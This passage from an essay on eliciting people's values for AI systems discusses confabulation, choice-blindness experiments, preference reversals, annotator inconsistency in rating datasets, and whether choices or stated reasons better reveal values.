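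It is also unclear whether a pattern in someone's verdicts must be a value. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect how people represent events outside morality. Their evidence suggests that the distinctions influence moral judgment through these representations. If so, the verdicts of some people who can't state the principle about means were shaped by how they understand events, not by a moral commitment they have overlooked. On reflection, they might or might not approve of that influence.

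### What inventing reasons might be good for

In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning is mainly for argument, which would explain why people produce reasons even after they have made a judgment. A speaker wants others to accept what she says, and listeners want to avoid being misled. Arguments help both, because a listener who doesn't trust the speaker can still check whether her conclusion follows. On this view, looking only for arguments in one's own favour is efficient, because the other side can supply the objections. We would therefore expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons, and more demanding when they assess someone else's.

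In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a version of the choice blindness trick to test how people evaluate their own arguments. People gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong.

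In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, the psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that reasoning also helps people think on their own, by imagining possibilities and working out consequences. Other evidence suggests that listeners don't reliably scrutinize arguments when they should. Stanley and colleagues report from earlier work that people who read reasons against their decision in a moral dilemma rarely changed their minds. They judged the reasons in a biased way and ended up more confident. A person who has just solved a logic puzzle has little to lose by rejecting a bad argument, which may be why people seem to judge arguments better in the puzzles than in the dilemmas.

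If Mercier and Sperber are right, reasoning is at its weakest in a values interview. The participant produces reasons for their own view, the chatbot helps put them into words, and neither has the job of disagreeing.

Fiery Cushman, who led the study of the three principles, proposed in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that rationalization has a more private function. Habit, instinct and social norms guide much of what people do without their calculating how best to achieve their goals. These influences can still carry useful information, because past rewards, evolution or other people's experience have shaped them. A person who treats their own act as if it were rational can work out which beliefs and desires would have made it rational, and then adopt them.

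Suppose a man never lends money to relatives simply because his parents never did. When asked why, he decides that he must care about keeping debts out of the family. That wasn't his reason, but his parents' habit may have reflected how loans affect families. He can now apply the idea to a case the habit doesn't cover, such as renting a flat to his nephew. Cushman calls such a rationalization a useful fiction. If the man goes on to live by it, his answer was closer to adopting a value than to reporting one he already held.

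The commentaries on Cushman's article question whether this is what rationalization is for. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that rationalization is irrational and self-serving, even if useful, because people do it to relieve the discomfort of having acted badly and to keep a good opinion of themselves. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka suggest that adopting the invented reasons may make people more predictable to others without making their beliefs more accurate. Quilty-Dunn's objection matters more for values cards, because a fine-sounding principle can come from a grudge, as it did for the manager who mistook her dislike of an employee for a concern about respect. On Cushman's account, rationalization is only as useful as the habits it starts from, and the invented reason doesn't reveal whether there was any wisdom in those habits.

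### Asking about abortion instead of apartments

The renters who reported their own weights accurately had no verdict to defend, and their self-respect didn't depend on whether they cared more about the kitchen or the street. Someone who picks the abortion question in a values interview has often held a view for years and knows which answers their friends would approve of. Haidt warned in 2001 that interviews in which a stranger questions every judgment may produce "an unnaturally reasoned form of moral judgment". The renters' accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how accurately this participant will report their own reasons.

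McHugh and colleagues expect dumbfounding mainly where people have learned to condemn something without ever discussing it, as with many taboos. But public debate about an issue doesn't always prevent dumbfounding. On his website, Haidt recalls an interview study in which conservatives were more often dumbfounded than liberals about sexual morality, with the largest differences over homosexuality, which was bitterly contested at the time. People who have heard the arguments on an issue can also use them to defend a judgment no matter how they reached it. The Swedes who defended reversed opinions on surveillance and migration found reasons easily.

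Participants may find it easier to give reasons for their judgments of people than for their judgments of acts. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when justifying a judgment of someone's character than when justifying a judgment of the harmless but offensive act that person had committed. The question about an admired person in Moral Graph Elicitation may help for a similar reason. It should make cards easier to write, but participants who find more to say may not be any closer to identifying what moves them.

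An interviewer can test whether a reason affects a participant's judgments by changing the fact it depends on. If a participant opposes abortion because life is sacred, the interviewer could ask what they think about discarding embryos at a fertility clinic, or about the death penalty. If their answers fit the reason, it has some influence on their judgments, even if they first thought of it during the interview. Otherwise, they may be relying on a narrower principle, such as protecting the innocent, or the reason may have no influence. The interviewer would have to ask gently, because a participant who drops a reason under questioning may still hold it. For example, the students who heard that no harm had occurred stopped mentioning harm but continued to believe in it.

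## Is a stated value a report or a commitment?

A participant who tells an interviewer that life is sacred may be describing how they came to oppose abortion. They may also be declaring what they stand by and want others to hold them to. If the belief had no influence on their judgment, the description is false, but the declaration isn't, because it makes no claim about the past, just as a couple's promise to be faithful doesn't.

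The objection rests on treating a values card as a report (premise 1) and on the claim that false reports make a bad target for an AI system (premise 4). Both premises look weaker if people partly make a value their own by stating it. Several philosophers have defended this idea, and psychologists have tested a similar one by checking whether people keep opinions that an experimenter tricked them into defending.

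### How stating a value could make it one's own

The idea of constitutive criteria on a values card comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In his essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), he distinguished two ways of judging one's own desires. A woman who wants to gossip about a colleague but also wants to keep quiet can ask which would be more satisfying. She can also ask which desire is petty and which is decent. Taylor calls the second kind strong evaluation. He thinks that such evaluations are often half-formed until people put them into words, and that the words change them. If she starts to think of her gossip as disloyal instead of harmless, she will feel differently about the next chance to gossip. But Taylor also holds that people can describe their values wrongly, in ways that distort what matters to them. On his view, a values interview partly shapes the value it records, and the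 card can still describe that value wrongly.

Richard Moran reaches a similar view by thinking about belief. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) explain in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that he starts from the fact that people normally answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky. In the same way, a person can answer whether she values candour by considering whether candour is worth caring about. Moran thinks we should take her word for it because it is up to her to make up her mind, not because she is an expert observer of her own psychology. He calls this kind of answer an avowal.

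Avowals won't reveal much about how people differ or what they would give up when two values conflict, because most people who consider whether honesty and patience are worth caring about will decide that they are. Strijbos and de Bruin use an example to raise another problem. A parent sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. When the parent's spouse objects, the parent thinks it over and reaches the same conclusion. Eventually the spouse stops listening to the conclusions and wants the parent to deal with whatever keeps them at the office.

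Moran regards techniques for managing one's own habits as outside interference, in which a person treats their mind as an object. Strijbos and de Bruin think this is a false contrast, since someone can have good reasons for going jogging to clear their head or asking a friend for support. They prefer Victoria McGeer's account, on which people earn authority about their own minds by living up to what they say. Her account is part of a wider view called mindshaping, which holds that people talk about beliefs and desires to influence behavior as well as to explain it. A father who tells his daughter that she is sorry for hitting her brother is partly teaching her to be sorry. Adults can do the same to themselves. A woman who calls herself a candid friend gives herself and her friends a standard for judging how she acts afterward.

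De Bruin and Strijbos apply this to an imaginary shopper, Josephine, in *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (2019). She takes part in the stocking experiment, picks a pair because of its position and wrongly says that she picked it for its knit. After that, she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to her friends. When somebody tells her what caused her first choice, she answers that she had never thought about stockings before the experiment, but that she noticed the knit that day and it stayed with her. Her explanation of the first choice is still false, but de Bruin and Strijbos think we should believe her when she now says that she likes the knit, because she has made that true.

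### From a false explanation to a real value

The argument has four steps:

- (a) A person who states a value takes a stand on what is worth caring about, and doesn't only describe the past.
- (b) This stand gives them and other people a standard for their later choices.
- (c) People can often bring their later choices into line with that standard.
- (d) If they do, the value guides their choices, whatever caused the one they were explaining.

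If all four hold, a reason that had nothing to do with a past choice may still guide later ones.

Step (a) holds for the recommendations to ChatGPT on a values card, but not for what people say they paid attention to in the past, because nothing they do later can make that true. Premise 1 is therefore true of only part of a card.

Steps (b) and (d) are fairly safe. Step (c) is an empirical claim, and the philosophers offer examples but little evidence for it. De Bruin and Strijbos also admit that to live up to what you have said, you need to know what makes you behave as you do, which makes (c) harder to accept. A person who is badly wrong about the causes of their behavior will probably be bad at changing it, so confabulation is a problem for commitments too. If Ruth doesn't know that a superb application can make her think less of the next thing she reads, she can't guard against it, however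 sincerely she commits to being fair.

Constantine Sandis defends stated reasons without relying on what people do later. He argued in 2015 that psychologists who study confabulation often confuse the considerations people act on with the causes that explain why those considerations moved them. On this view, Ruth correctly reports her reason for speaking up, because she never treated the other application as a reason for anything. The distinction is a good one, and under it many of the answers that psychologists have counted as errors are correct. But a person who picked a blonde woman's photograph, was handed a dark-haired woman's instead, and claimed to have chosen it for the dark hair is still wrong, because dark hair was not a consideration that person acted on.

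Lisa Bortolotti accepts that people often explain their choices badly, but thinks they can still know what they chose. In one of her examples, which de Bruin and Strijbos discuss, a man called Roberto takes the rightmost stockings because of their position but says he took them because they were the brightest. Bortolotti considers his explanation ill-grounded but his choice authentic, because he reports it sincerely and endorses it. She also sees benefits in everyday confabulation like this. Roberto can't give the true explanation because he has never heard of position effects, but having some explanation helps him see himself as competent and coherent.

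Those benefits go to Roberto. A developer who wants to know what Roberto values benefits only if his sense of coherence makes him act more coherently. De Bruin and Strijbos make a similar reply to Bortolotti. They agree that hardly anyone cares whether Roberto sticks to his taste in stockings. But if he says that he loves his children equally, or that discrimination is wrong, other people will want to see him act on it before they believe him.

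### Values that somebody else put there

If people make a value their own by living up to it, it shouldn't matter how they came to state it. A value that an experimenter planted by trickery or an interviewer suggested would then count as much as one the person had worked out over years. This looks wrong, and it is a serious problem for the mindshaping view.

Suppose Lena, a Swedish student, disagrees with a proposal to move schools from local to state control. A researcher secretly changes her answer to agreement. Lena doesn't notice, and explains that children in poor towns deserve teachers as good as anyone else's. A week later, she still supports state control. When the researcher then tells her about the switch, she might feel cheated and return to her first opinion. Or she might say that she had never thought about the poor towns before, and that the argument convinces her no matter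 how she came across it.

If she keeps the opinion on those grounds, it seems fair to call it hers. People pick up many of their convictions by accident, from a teacher or a book left on a train, and don't disown them when they remember the source. Before the researcher tells her, her support for state control means much less, because she is trying to stay consistent with a decision she never made. Josephine's case is persuasive largely because she learns what really caused her first choice and keeps the preference anyway. The mindshaping view can give the right answer about Lena if it requires the same of her.

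Several experiments have followed people after a switch, and each covers part of Lena's story.

### Choosing the same faces again

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked 40 people to choose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs, and three times handed them the face they had rejected. After explaining a choice, participants rated both faces. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, with no switches. When they had been given the face they chose the first time, they picked it again in 93.3% of cases. After a switch, they picked their original choice only 56.6% of the time. They did so in 82.5% of cases where they had noticed the switch at some point, but in only 43.8% of cases where they had not, which means that after an unnoticed switch they chose the face they had first rejected more than half the time.

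Some of the gap between 82.5% and 43.8% may come from how strong people's preferences were before the switch. People with a clear favourite are more likely both to notice that they have the wrong face and to choose their favourite again. The gap therefore doesn't show how much noticing a switch helps people keep their original preference.

People also spent longer looking at the face in their hand, which alone might have made them like it more. Johansson and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with another 40 people. Twenty of them chose, explained and chose again, and repeated their original choice 61.6% of the time after a switch. The other 20 looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, and repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time. Believing that they had chosen the face seems to have influenced people's later choices beyond any effect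 of looking at it longer.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) looked for the same effect over a longer period in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. In Singapore, 32 people used a computer to choose one face from each of 20 pairs. They explained ten of their choices, five of them after the faces had been switched. About six minutes later, they rated the attractiveness of each face separately, and 25 people did so again online an average of 16 days later. The table shows how much more attractive people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings.

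| | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose and explained | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a switched choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, people liked a face more if they had explained why they chose it, and their preference shrank if they had explained the other face. Neither effect appeared two weeks later. Among the twelve people who had openly reported at least one switch, the original choice kept a lead of 0.52 after the switches they reported and 0.22 after the ones they didn't. With only 60 switches to compare, this difference could easily be due to chance.

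The researchers had told everyone about the switching at the end of the first session, so the following two weeks are also the closest these studies come to testing disclosure. Participants may have dropped the planted preferences because they knew about the switching, or the preferences may have faded. Fading seems to me the more likely explanation for most of the change.

People also lost their extra liking for faces they had really chosen and explained, even though the disclosure gave them no reason to give it up.

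### Political opinions a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to the first half of Lena's story. The researchers asked 140 people at Lund University to rate their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the experimenter went over four answers with them, including those two. Half of the participants only read out their position, and the other half also explained it. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people.

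Participants corrected about half of the switched answers and accepted the rest. The next table shows how often their later ratings fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted switches, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Accepted switches, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Corrected switches, first experiment | 10% | 10% |
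| Corrected switches, second experiment | 6% | 8% |
| Answers nobody switched, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Answers nobody switched, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

Planted opinions can evidently last a week. As with the faces, people were more likely to accept a switch if they were less sure of their original answer, so these figures don't apply to firm convictions.

Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. In the two experiments combined, people who accepted a switched answer and only read it out moved about 20 points towards it within minutes, while those who also explained it moved about 30. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. How long people talked made no detectable difference. The larger shifts among people who gave reasons fit the idea that people commit themselves to a position by arguing for it. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected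 more of the switches, so the ones who still accepted them may have been easier to move. Across all switched answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about three points in each experiment, which could have been chance.

Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick only after the final survey. Their participants are like Lena during the week when she doesn't know.

### From opinions to votes

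An opinion about schools may last without affecting anything else a person thinks or does. Three studies tested whether planted answers influence a larger political choice.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) approached voters in two Swedish cities towards the end of the 2010 election campaign. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a 100 mm line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then gave their views on 12 issues that divided the two. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly replaced the answers with a set that favoured the other side. These participants corrected 22% of the switched answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. When they marked their voting intention again, they had moved an average of 15.9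 mm towards that camp, compared with 1.7 mm for the 47 people whose answers were not switched.

The researchers report that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition. This includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who began undecided and then chose a coalition. Only 10% switched coalitions, and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Even these changes were partly a sensible response to false evidence, since a voter who has apparently agreed with her opponents on ten issues out of 12 has a reason to reconsider her vote. People also moved further when the total was more lopsided. The researchers didn't track how participants voted in the election, and they revealed the trick straight after the second marking.

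Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried this in Argentina before the 2015 presidential run-off and found no such effect (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Trained magicians switched the answers of 56 people in Buenos Aires, who noticed 40% of the switches they had to explain. Nobody who had named a candidate changed to the other one, whereas about five people would have at the Swedish rate of 10%. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, the program moved two answers just past the midpoint and told participants that an algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those whose answers the program had not changed, a difference that could have been due to chance.

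The studies differ in several ways that might explain this. The Argentine result counts changes of candidate, so it would miss voters who only became less certain, the more common change in Sweden. Argentine parties also don't divide neatly into left and right, and a list of issues may have had less to do with people's votes. Some participants there said the questions hadn't touched on their political beliefs, and others felt too strongly against the other party to vote for it. In Sweden, about half of those who didn't move mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before. People in both countries seem to have resisted the planted answers by relying on an existing allegiance.

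Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, altered people's answers to make them look more moderate, rather than to move them to the other side. Six weeks before the 2016 election, they had 122 people in New York compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage. For 69 of them, the researchers moved most of the answers towards the middle and told them the overall result was "open-minded". These participants corrected 12% of the changes they were asked to explain, and 94% justified the overall result. Yet they saw the candidates as just as far apart in competence as people whose answers hadn't been changed. Among 498 people online, participants corrected 41% of the changes, and just over 70% of each candidate's supporters justified being open-minded. The average rating of the two candidates again showed no clear effect,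 but this is a weak test, because shifts towards the middle by Clinton and Trump supporters would partly cancel out.

People also accept being called open-minded more easily than being told they hold the opposite opinion. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". Their participants fluently defended a flattering description of themselves without changing their overall judgment of the candidates. A participant in a values interview could do the same with a flattering card.

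### Predicting people and acting in their name

How much a false report matters depends on what a developer uses it for. Suppose the parent who keeps working late now says that evenings are for the children. A program that predicts whether the parent will accept a meeting at seven should predict yes, because the parent has always accepted. An assistant that answers invitations for the parent should decline, or at least ask.

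The prediction is accurate only if the stated value is among the causes of what the parent does. The value need not have caused any earlier choice, since people change, but earlier choices are usually the best evidence that it will cause later ones. A stated value can therefore support a prediction only if it caused earlier choices or there is some other sign that it has become a cause.

The assistant doesn't need that to decline the meeting. It's enough that the parent has asked it to and stands by the request. A patient can likewise refuse an operation for a reason that first occurred to her that morning, and her doctor shouldn't check whether the same reason guided her past decisions. But the doctor should worry if she was tricked into agreeing to something and would take it back if she knew. A person's endorsement justifies acting in their name as long as they wouldn't withdraw it on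 learning how it came about.

Premise 4 is therefore strong when developers use values cards to forecast what people will do, but much weaker when they use the cards to decide what a system may do for people who still endorse those values. Moral Graph Elicitation falls somewhere in between, since it is meant to elicit values that people endorse and have also lived by.

### Telling a commitment from a passing remark

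If a stated value is a commitment, it should last over time, survive the person's learning where it came from, and change what the person does. Some of these criteria are harder to meet than others.

Persistence is the easiest test to run and the weakest, since even a planted opinion can last a week. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If Lena had returned to her old opinion by the next day without prompting, her speech about the poor towns would have been little more than an answer to the question she had just been asked.

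Disclosing the switch would separate Lena's two possible reactions, but only if she believed it had happened. According to de Bruin and Strijbos, participants in choice blindness experiments sometimes doubt the researchers who reveal the switch. Video of it might convince them. Others may drop an opinion out of embarrassment, or cling to it for the same reason, so it makes sense to ask again some days later. It would also help to question the reason Lena gave. If she learned that state control leaves poor towns with worse teachers and still supported it, she would be defending her answer rather than the children. Outside the laboratory, people may not know what to disclose. No one could tell Ruth about the colleague's application unless they had already discovered its effect.

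A change in conduct is the best evidence of the three, but none of these experiments observed it. The closest they came was recording voting intentions. It is also easy to judge conduct too strictly. De Bruin and Strijbos point out that people don't expect one another to match words and deeds perfectly, and a parent who still misses some dinners may be committed to being there. The parent's response to those failures matters. A parent who apologises and asks a colleague to stop booking meetings after five is treating the value as a standard. But if the parent explains every week how much family matters and changes nothing, the spouse has good reason to stop listening.

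## Are choices more reliable than reasons?

A spouse who stops listening to explanations and looks at the calendar is treating conduct as better evidence than words. Premise 5 is the general form of this view, that choices are more reliable evidence of people's values than the reasons people state. The case for dropping thick elicitation depends on this premise.

### Why people trust choices

In 1948, the economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose rationally. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) summarises the view of people in this tradition as "talk is cheap". A tenant who pays $200 a month more to live on a quiet street gives up other things the money would buy, while someone can tell an interviewer that quiet matters to them without giving up anything.

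Costly choices are also hard to fake. A man can claim to be generous in a sentence, but to appear generous by his conduct he would have to give money away for years. Choosing doesn't require introspection either. A patient who can't say why she prefers one doctor can still keep going back to him, and the record of her visits will contain no confabulated reason. Finally, people often fail to do what they say they value or intend, which psychologists call the intention–behavior gap.

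People's choices about rent and donations are credible because they have to bear the consequences. This argument is much weaker for the choices that train chatbots. An annotator earns the same fee whichever answer they mark as better, and doesn't have to live with that answer. An annotator who wants to seem kind can simply pick the kinder one.

The argument also assumes that people have a preference before they choose, so that the choice can reveal it.

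### Two bets and two rankings

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, and it depends partly on how the question is asked. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 described preference reversals, in which people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

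Suppose Omar can have one of two bets. The safe bet gives him a 90% chance of winning $10, and the long shot gives him a 10% chance of winning $90. On average they pay the same:

Safe bet: 0.9 × $10 = $9

Long shot: 0.1 × $90 = $9

Omar chooses the safe bet over the long shot. Someone then asks him the lowest price he would accept for each bet if he owned it, and he says $8 for the safe bet and $14 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to him, he must prefer the long shot, which contradicts his choice.

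If Omar is also willing to buy at those prices, a trader could sell him the long shot for $14, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $8. Omar would agree to every step and end up with neither bet and $6 less.

The usual explanation is that the question directs Omar's attention. When he has to name a price, he starts from the size of the prize and doesn't lower it enough for the poor odds. When he has to pick one bet, he gives the odds more weight. If he plays the bets for real money, the price he names commits him just as much as his choice does, so the reversal is between two of his actions and can't be dismissed as a gap between talk and action. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) likewise starts from evidence that people's preference for risk changes considerably with how it is measured.

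If annotators behave like Omar, they might pick one chatbot answer in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score out of 100. The developer's choice of interface would then partly determine which answer counts as better.

Constructed preferences can still be informative. If an annotator picks answer A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points. They worry more about choices that shift with wording or order, because the reward model will learn to respond to the wording. More annotators wouldn't help, because if a thousand people all overprice the long shot for the same reason, their average price will also be too high.

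### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Some answers don't express even a constructed preference. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a scale according to how much information they carry about values. Non-attitudes carry none, constructed preferences carry some, and genuine preferences carry the most. They add a category for artifacts, where the task or the way the annotator did it went wrong. To apply these categories, they searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases in which the same person had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least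 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

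These counts cover only unstable ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The same person rated both items in each of 683 nearly identical pairs, and in about 80% of the pairs the two scores were less than 15 points apart. People also have little reason to care how a chatbot responds to a greeting.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, is more worrying because its annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Such extreme cases were rare, but when two prompts meant the same thing, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

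The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13.19 points on the 100-point scale, so their inconsistencies don't mostly cancel out as random ones would. This helps to explain why removing the least consistent annotators flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. The paper's summary seems to overstate the effect of this removal on average ratings by describing it as a 13-point shift. That figure is the gap between the more and the less consistent half of the annotators. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

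It is also unclear whether consistent annotators give better verdicts. Someone who rates almost everything at 95 has little room to disagree with themselves by 15 points, so severe raters may look consistent partly because their ratings are close to the top of the scale. The flips show only that the verdict depends on which annotators a developer keeps, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

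Consistency checks also miss annotators who understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest statistical comparisons between groups, or interviews about how annotators interpret the criteria. In the interviews, the developer would be asking for reasons to find out what the choices mean.

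### The same patients, ten times over

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online to decide which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

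In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and over 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The other three were hard. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and could work ten hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent, could work 30 hours a week, had waited two years longer and was overweight. About 63% of answers favoured A.

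The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. This share was at least 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time for all six pairs.

A stability of 86% sounds high, but the lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who tossed a coin 20 times would average about 59%. Suppose a person favours patient A 86% of the time. The chance of getting the same answer on two occasions is

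0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

So a developer who asked this person the same question twice would get conflicting answers about a quarter of the time. In surveys that collect moral judgments for AI systems, people usually answer each question only once.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair). They also changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as a sensible person might do with a close call.

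The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and compared what the models predicted for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. When the choices came from a fixed rule, the agreement was about 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to only 60 choices. Models of two different people agreed on about 73%. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates the real difference, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise. Still, a single session is only a rough guide to what someone would decide in another.

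Choices in this study were therefore very stable where almost everyone agreed, but a developer hardly needs a survey for those cases. Reasons might be more stable than choices in hard cases. Someone torn between years of life and dependents could say in every session that they consider both, yet choose A on Monday and B on Thursday. A values card listing both would describe this person more faithfully than either choice, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide between A and B.

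### What people say about themselves, and what they do in a laboratory

Nobody seems to have run the ideal test, which would retest values cards and choices in the same people. Psychologists have come closest with attitudes to risk, where they can compare three kinds of evidence. The first is people's answers to questionnaires about how willing they are to take risks. The second is their reports of how often they do risky things, such as smoking. The third is behavioral tasks, in which they choose between lotteries or play games, usually for real money.

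Frey and colleagues gave 39 such measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and repeated them with 109 people six months later. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people. The first column of figures below shows the average correlation between people's two scores. The second shows estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

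| | Frey and colleagues, after six months | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How people describe their attitude to risk | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| How often they say they do risky things | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| What they do in tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The tasks came last in both studies, even though they usually involved money and the questionnaires didn't. They should have come first if choices were simply more reliable than words.

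The tasks also correlated weakly with one another. In Frey and colleagues' study, the average correlation was 0.08 between two behavioral measures and 0.06 between a behavioral measure and a questionnaire. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites a benchmark of at least 0.5 for measures meant to capture the same thing. A person who takes risks in a lottery task may well be cautious in a balloon-inflating game, and the researchers suggest that each task's instructions and format lead people to construct a different preference. The payments may also have been too small to make people care.

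A questionnaire lets someone draw on years of driving, investing and holidays when she judges whether she takes risks, while a behavioral task samples one afternoon. She could still be consistently wrong about herself. Frey and colleagues respond with evidence on impulsivity, where the judgments of people who know someone correlate at about 0.5 with her self-description and at only about 0.1 with her behavior in tasks. Her friends may have absorbed some of her stories about herself, but they have also seen how she behaves in daily life.

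Self-control shows a similar pattern. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks, and retested 150 of them within four months. Scores were stable on the questionnaires but not on most of the tasks. This is partly because people differ less from one another on the tasks, so small fluctuations are enough to change their ranks, which lowers the correlation between the two sessions. Better statistical models have produced high reliability for some tasks of mental control, so the poor figures also partly reflect how researchers score the tasks.

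Improving the scores may not be enough, however. When Eisenberg and colleagues combined the task results into five broader scores, these were stable over time but still barely predicted how people's lives were going. The questionnaires predicted this modestly. The comparison somewhat favours questionnaires, since people reported the outcomes themselves, and someone who overstates their self-control on a questionnaire may also do so when reporting outcomes.

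A defender of choices can fairly object that a laboratory game is a poor stand-in for real conduct, and reports of real conduct are more stable. Reports of smoking are the most stable, with an estimated reliability of 0.91. But people keep smoking partly because they are addicted, and many wish they didn't smoke, so the most reliable behavior in the data is a poor guide to what smokers value. Reported conduct in the ethical domain had a reliability of only 0.18.

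There is less evidence about values themselves. Broad values are fairly stable, but some are more closely linked to behavior than others. Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz found in 2003 that people who valued stimulation or tradition reported acting accordingly much more than others did, but that the link was weak for benevolence, conformity, security and achievement. They suggested that social pressure might explain the weak links, because if nearly everyone has to behave considerately, considerate behavior doesn't show who cares most about it. Values cards tend to describe considerate behavior, so the most common kind of card may also be the hardest to confirm from what people do.

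### What people open and what they want to see

Social media companies apply something like premise 5 every day. Their algorithms predict which posts a user will reply to, share or spend time on, and rank those posts higher. Users give up some of their attention when they do these things, so this looks like a better test of the rule than a laboratory game.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for the study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

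Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the other set. The algorithm's tweets were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the opposing side. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. For politics, then, the company would reach different conclusions from its users' behavior and from their ratings.

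The same tension persists on the platform, now called X. A newer study, reported by 404 Media (2026), found that X's algorithm prioritized engagement above all else and showed more ragebait to people who identified as Democrats.

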